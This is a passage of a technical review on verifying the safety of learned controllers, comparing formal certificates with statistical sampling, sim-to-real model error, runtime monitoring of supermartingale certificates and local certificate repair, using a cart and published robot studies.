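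Carefully written programs round upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so the true value always lies between them. A proof assistant such as Lean goes further by checking exact statements. Even in LLM2Cert, Lean checked only 43 of the 296 conditions behind the verified certificates. The other 253 rely on the SMT solvers, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel.

A checker cannot detect that it was given the wrong system. For an "integrator chain" with three state variables, Abate and colleagues report a certificate that guarantees safety for five steps with probability 75%. Every coordinate starts between −10 and 10 and must stay between −10.1 and 10.1. From the permitted start (10, 5, 0), the printed equations move the first coordinate to 10 + 0.1 · 5 = 10.5, plus noise with variance 0.1, so the system has about a 90% chance of being unsafe after one step. Either the certificate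 is invalid or the printed benchmark differs from the one the program solved. A misprint is plausible, because in another benchmark the printed initial set lies outside the printed state space. Simulating a few dozen runs from the corners of the initial set would catch this kind of mistake, so sampling is worthwhile even when there is a proof.

### A small proof or a large sample?

The main argument for proofs is that they cover rare scenarios that sampling misses. Abate and colleagues describe a model, with ten continuous state variables, of two self-driving cars that move into the same gap from opposite sides. In three versions of the problem, ordinary sampling found no collisions, so it estimated the collision probability as zero. A better method estimated it at between about 0.5 and 8 in a million.

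However, that better method is also a form of sampling. It copies the runs that come close to a collision and continues from there, so it reaches rare events through a series of more common ones. If a tenth of runs get through each of six successive stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Defenders of sampling can also point out that observing zero failures doesn't prove zero risk, and that the (ε, δ) guarantee allows for this.

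Critics of proofs mainly object that a theorem about a two-variable pendulum is hardly evidence about a walking robot. The robot has more variables, and its feet hit the floor, which changes the forces abruptly and makes Lipschitz constants huge or nonexistent. None of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks in these two categories involves a legged robot. Defenders of proofs can answer that a bound of 1% per eight-second run is far too weak for many machines. Lowering the bound to one in a billion by plain sampling would take 4.6 billion runs, or nearly 1,200 years of simulated walking.

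The case for sampling is currently stronger for large trained policies because the alternative is usually no guarantee at all. A proof for Walker2D with noisy sensors, from an initial set that includes mid-stride postures, would change that. A proof for the quadrotor in realistic gusts would be an easier first step, since its current proofs include no wind.

A blind test could address doubts about sampling. One team would hide rare faults of known probability in large simulators, and another would estimate the failure rates. The faults would include narrow ones like the cart's brake fault, because the copying method depends on recognizing which runs are close to failing, and a narrow fault may give no warning. If the second team accurately estimated rates as low as one in a million, the objection about rare scenarios would be much weaker.

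## Does a result about the model hold for the real system?

Every guarantee so far applies to a model with transition function f and disturbance w. A worst-case proof carries over to a real machine if, at every step, some w_t in W satisfies x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t) for the machine's actual states and actions. A probabilistic guarantee also requires these values of w_t to have the assumed distribution, regardless of what happened earlier in the run.

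A model can break these conditions in several ways, which we compare using the cart. Each row below changes one thing about the real cart, while the verifier keeps using x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, where the pushes w_t are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 meters. The last column is the probability that the cart would be more than two meters from the middle at some late step if the track had no ends.

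| What the model gets wrong | Real cart | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As modeled | 0.05% |
| A parameter | Motor delivers 80% of each command | 0.14% |
| Perception | Sensor reads half a meter too low | 0.5% |
| A missing state | Commands take effect one step late | 1.0% |
| Independence of the noise | Correlation of 0.8 between successive pushes | 2.3% |
| A shift in the noise | Extra constant push of 0.5 meters | 4.2% |

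The verifier would report 0.05% in every row. The constant push is only one standard deviation of the disturbance, but it moves the cart's long-run average position to the solution of x = 0.5x + 0.5, which is one meter from the middle. The right end of the track is then 1.7 standard deviations of the cart's position away instead of 3.5.

### Folding model error into the disturbance

A common response is to count model error as part of w. This is always possible for the cart because f adds w to everything else, so any discrepancy can be written as a push. With the weak motor, the cart really follows x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + w_t, which equals 0.5x_t plus a combined disturbance of 0.1x_t + w_t.

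If the verifier then treats the combined disturbance as independent noise, it will underestimate how often the cart leaves the track. In a long log, the disturbance would have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.504, almost exactly as in the model. Independent noise with that spread would put the cart off the track 0.06% of the time. The true figure is 0.14%, more than twice as high, because the combined disturbance pushes outward when the cart is already far out.

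A steady wind is worse. Suppose it adds 0.5 meters to every push on half of all days and subtracts 0.5 meters on the others. Over a year the pushes average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Independent normal pushes with that spread give a probability of 1.4%, but the true probability is 4.2% every day. It is higher because a steady wind keeps pushing the same way, so its effects don't partly cancel as those of independent pushes do.

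Worst-case verification covers both the steady wind and the weak motor if W is large enough. If the other pushes never exceed 0.5 meters, a steady wind of 0.5 meters raises the largest total to one meter, the most the cart can tolerate. A proof that assumes |w| ≤ 0.5, a bound chosen on a calm day, does not cover this wind.

If the error varies with the state, making W larger everywhere gives a looser bound than necessary. The weak motor's error is at most 0.2 meters anywhere on the track. If we add this to pushes of up to 0.5 meters, we can prove that the cart stays within 1.4 meters of the middle. If we use the exact bound 0.1|x| instead, we can prove that it stays within 1.25 meters. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a bound of this kind from data, as a function of the state and the action.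 They design a controller for a simple model plus this bounded disturbance, and guarantee with high confidence that the controller meets its requirement in a detailed simulator. They tested it on simulators of a small wheeled robot and a pendulum, so the guarantee doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the physical machine.

Missing states are the hardest kind of error to treat as a disturbance. If the cart's commands take effect one step late, it follows x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5x_{t−1} + w_t. With pushes of up to 0.5 meters, a cart that starts at rest in the middle never gets more than 1.67 meters away, so it is safe. If we instead model the delay as a disturbance, its size is 0.5|x_t − x_{t−1}|, which can be as large as r when we know only that both positions are within r of the middle. The bound on the next position is then 0.5r + r + 0.5, which is more than r for every r, so we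 can't prove that any interval is invariant. The proof only works if we add the previous command to the state.

### When the surroundings change

A disturbance can also come from another agent that behaves differently after deployment. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines neural driving controllers in a highway simulator, where the car in front normally follows a standard model of human driving. One controller tied to that model crashed in 996 of 1,000 cases when the front car braked instead. Hard braking is rare in the training environment, so reinforcement learning can do little to correct the policy's response to it.

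Perception caused similar trouble in an older experiment. *Case Study* (2019) tested verified neural controllers on a physical racing car that steered using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Shiny surfaces can deflect the beams and produce false distances. With all reflective surfaces covered, the car drove safely about 90% of the time, and LiDAR faults caused the remaining crashes. It crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered. When the researchers added the same patterns of faults to their simulator, the simulated car crashed too, but they could not train a controller that tolerated the faults.

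### A cart-pole and a quadrotor on real hardware

Curcio and colleagues provided more recent physical evidence in an August 2026 study of a cart-pole and a quadrotor. They started with a linear controller whose mathematical certificate covers an ellipsoid of starting states but does not account for anything the linear model leaves out. They then trained a neural policy, checked it on sampled scenarios with ε = δ = 1%, enlarged the ellipsoid along one axis, and repeated these steps until they could not enlarge it along any axis.

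The final region was 6.14 times larger by volume than the certified region for the cart-pole and 224 times larger for the quadrotor. In both cases the ellipsoid grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, but volume multiplies across dimensions, and the cart-pole has four state variables while the quadrotor has twelve. The certified region is backed by a proof about a simplified model, whereas the final region is backed by a statistical claim about a simulator.

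On the physical cart-pole, the researchers compared the linear controller with two neural policies, one trained without noise and the other with independent normal noise on its readings and commands. Each run lasted 20 seconds, with or without a powerful fan blowing. The table gives the settling times in seconds.

| Starting distance | Linear | Neural | Neural, noise-trained | Linear, fan | Neural, fan | Neural, noise-trained, fan |
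|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 19.1 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 m | 20.0 | 14.0 | 1.4 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.28 m | 19.3 | 18.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 1.2 |

The noise-trained policy settled within two seconds every time. All three controllers earned similar total rewards, which suggests that none of them dropped the pole. The quadrotor had to fly through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage, and the noise-trained policy had the smallest tracking error with and without the fan. The other neural policy flew faster but less smoothly, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

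The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers ran each hardware test. If every entry in the table is one run, the noise-trained policy had six runs on the physical cart-pole. Six runs without a failure show, with 99% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 54%. Single runs can also be misleading. From the farthest start, the linear controller settled eight times faster with the fan than without it, but that isn't good evidence that wind helps. Verifying the 1% limit on the physical cart-pole would take 459 runs without a failure from random starts, or about two and a half hours of running time plus resets, which is feasible in a laboratory.

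The fan tests are evidence of robustness, but they don't test the guarantee, because the training noise is independent from step to step and a fan's force is not. Some policies also failed outside the model even though they had passed the check. The method enlarges the region only after a policy passes, so the first-stage policies had passed on the smallest region. Yet the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the physical cart-pole, and neither first-stage policy completed the course in a detailed simulator supplied by the quadrotor's manufacturer. These runs may have left the small region that the check covered, or the model may have been wrong. The researchers conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware, but the later policies also had more training, which alone could explain the improvement.

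### Proofs for a range of parameters

If a parameter is uncertain but fixed, a verifier can prove safety for every value it might have. Mallik and Žikelić add the parameter to the state and hold it constant during each run. An ordinary supermartingale certificate for the enlarged system, a function of both the state and the parameter, then covers every possible value.

For the cart, let k be the fraction of each command that the motor delivers, anywhere from 80% to 120%. The enlarged state is (x, k), and

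$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = (1-0.5k)^2 x_t^2 + 0.25 \le 0.36\,x_t^2 + 0.25$$

The function B = x² therefore falls on average wherever |x| is at least 0.65 meters. The earlier reach-avoid proof with this function gave a 75% chance of reaching the target safely, and that result holds for every such motor if we widen the target from 0.6 to 0.65 meters. Because k is part of the state, it stays the same at every step, so we don't have to treat it as noise that is redrawn each time.

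The researchers' programs search for polynomial certificates and divide the parameter range into boxes where a requirement provably holds and boxes where its opposite provably holds. On three versions of a one-dimensional random walk, they classified at least 85% of the range in 83 to 144 seconds, with the faster of two solvers in each case. These problems are simple. In one worked example, the controller's action moves the walk forward by at least 0.1 at every step, so it is bound to reach its target. The method also lets the policy depend on the parameter, which a trained network can't do unless it receives a measurement of that parameter, such as how worn its motor is.

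### Between the time steps

A discrete-time model checks safety only at the sampling times, and a machine could enter X_u and leave again between two of them. We can build a continuous-time cart that matches ours exactly at every whole step:

$$dX = -0.693\,X\,dt + 0.680\,dW$$

where W is Brownian motion. The discrete cart takes about 1,950 steps on average to leave the track, while the continuous one takes only about 230. Most of its exits are brief, and it is back on the track by the next sample. A real cart has momentum and can't jitter like Brownian motion, so the difference would normally be smaller.

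Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, therefore give conditions that apply at every instant. They replace the average change over one step with the average rate of change, which mathematicians call the generator. For dX = a(X)dt + b(X)dW it is

$$\mathcal{G}B = a\,B' + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 B''$$

The second term comes from the noise, and certificates for deterministic systems don't include it. For the continuous cart and B = x², the generator is −1.386x² + 0.462, which is negative beyond 0.58 meters. The same function therefore still gives 75% for the 0.6-meter target, and the proof now covers the time between samples.

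Their program trains a smooth neural network as the certificate, bounds the generator over small cells, and splits any cell where the bound isn't negative. It found certificates for a pendulum with a neural policy and for a random process common in finance, both with two state variables. On average, training needed about 3 checks of about 15 seconds each for the pendulum, and about 11 checks of about 21 seconds each for the other system.

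Their certificates also give a probability of staying in the target forever. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The finance process satisfies this assumption, but the pendulum's noise has constant strength and would eventually drive the pendulum out of any bounded target. For the pendulum, only the claim about reaching the target safely can hold.

### Testing the assumptions in a new place

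A verifier can also keep the proof and estimate how likely its assumptions are to hold in a different environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* for systems that estimate their state from images. They assume that f and π are known and only the perception error is uncertain.

One method divides the state space into cells and records the perception errors in each cell. From these data it computes a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. In a new environment, the method uses fresh data to compute, for each cell, a Bayesian probability distribution over the possible error probabilities. The share of this distribution inside the old intervals is the degree of belief that the old model still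 applies in that cell.

In one test, an agent had to reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Under the model, its probability of success was guaranteed to be at least 58%. The median belief across cells was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment. For ten environments with a large bias in the estimates, the median belief rounded to zero at four decimal places, and the agent actually succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time.

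That is a clean separation, but the researchers left out smaller biases because they couldn't say whether those environments still fitted the model, and those are the cases where a user would need the most help. The median can also hide a complete mismatch in almost half the cells. The theorem behind the method covers a stricter version that uses the worst cell instead of the median, but the researchers found that version too sensitive to cells with little data. They also verified a 99.9% chance that a car would climb out of a valley, but from states where it was already climbing at top speed and only a few steps from the goal.

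### Monitoring a certificate during operation

Conditions may also change after testing. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, monitor a single run of the deployed system for evidence that its certificate no longer holds. A rise in the certificate's value at one step isn't enough evidence, since a value that falls on average can still rise by chance.

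Their monitor makes imaginary bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its wealth before each step. After the step, it computes a score W, which is positive if the certificate rose more than the proof allows on average, and is scaled to be at least −1. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By the inequality that bounded the gambler's chance of reaching 100 dollars, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm at that level, which is 20 for δ = 5%. This limit on false alarms holds however long the system runs and however the monitor chooses its stakes, provided it chooses each one before seeing the next step.

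The paper's example is a robot that steps one centimeter toward its target with probability 3/4 and slips back one centimeter with probability 1/4. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step −1/4. With a constant stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier under these probabilities is 1. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to one half, the wealth grows by about 9.7% per step in the long run and typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

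Smaller violations take much longer to detect. The researchers compared monitors that set stakes by weighting all past scores equally, favoring recent scores, or favoring scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in steps.

| Change after deployment | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
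|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Giving nearby states more weight helps when the certificate fails in only one region, because equal weights let good behavior elsewhere hide the failure. The team also monitored 16 neural policies under changed dynamics, using the logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues. The monitor that gave nearby states more weight raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the others did so in about 11%.

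An alarm is evidence that the proof no longer applies, but the machine may not be in danger. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the proof still applies, because with the controller 5% weaker, most runs ended without an alarm even though the condition failed at every step. A monitor helps prevent accidents only if it usually reacts before the first failure, and an alarm after 28,507 steps may be too late.

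### Repairing a certificate

If the change is a new obstacle, the old proof may still be valid almost everywhere. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the obstacle and change the certificate only inside it. They first keep the policy and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can look for weights that satisfy them on a grid, with a margin to cover the points in between. If there is no solution, they let the program adjust the policy inside the box too, and as a last resort they retrain both the policy and the certificate there. A final check ensures that the safety guarantee also holds for trajectories that cross the edge of the box.

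The method handled five successive obstacles on each of four benchmarks, with an average loss of 16.2% in reward. Retraining from scratch usually exceeded a two-hour limit. Where retraining succeeded, the researchers report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this figure comes from only three cases, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. The first repair on a pendulum took over 15 minutes because it needed local retraining, and the next two took under a minute and a half each. Such delays would be workable for an inspection robot that can stop and wait, but not for a car on a motorway.

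The repaired proof assumes that f is known exactly and has no disturbance, so it covers a new rock on the path but not a worn motor or a stronger wind. After an alarm caused by changed dynamics, someone would have to estimate the new f or W before the certificate could be repaired.

### Do verified policies fail less often?

None of these experiments compares verified and unverified policies on real machines. Curcio and colleagues deployed only controllers that had a certificate or passed their check. The reinforcement-learning baselines that failed this check in simulation never flew, so we don't know whether they would have crashed more often.

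A convincing experiment would train many policies with the same method and computing budget, check them all, and pair each one that passes with one that fails but earns a similar return. Operators who don't know which is which would run both on the same machine, from random starts and in conditions chosen beforehand. If the true failure rates were 5% and 1%, about 280 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The runs should be spread over many policies, because hundreds of runs of a single pair would mostly be evidence about that pair.

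The researchers should also record the state, action and sensor readings before each failure and check whether the failure was possible under the model. If most failures involve disturbances outside W or state variables missing from f, a tighter proof about the same model would prevent few of them, and the researchers should work on measuring the machine instead. If most failures are possible under the model but occur at a rate above the certified ε, the proof, the sampling or the assumed distribution of w is probably wrong.
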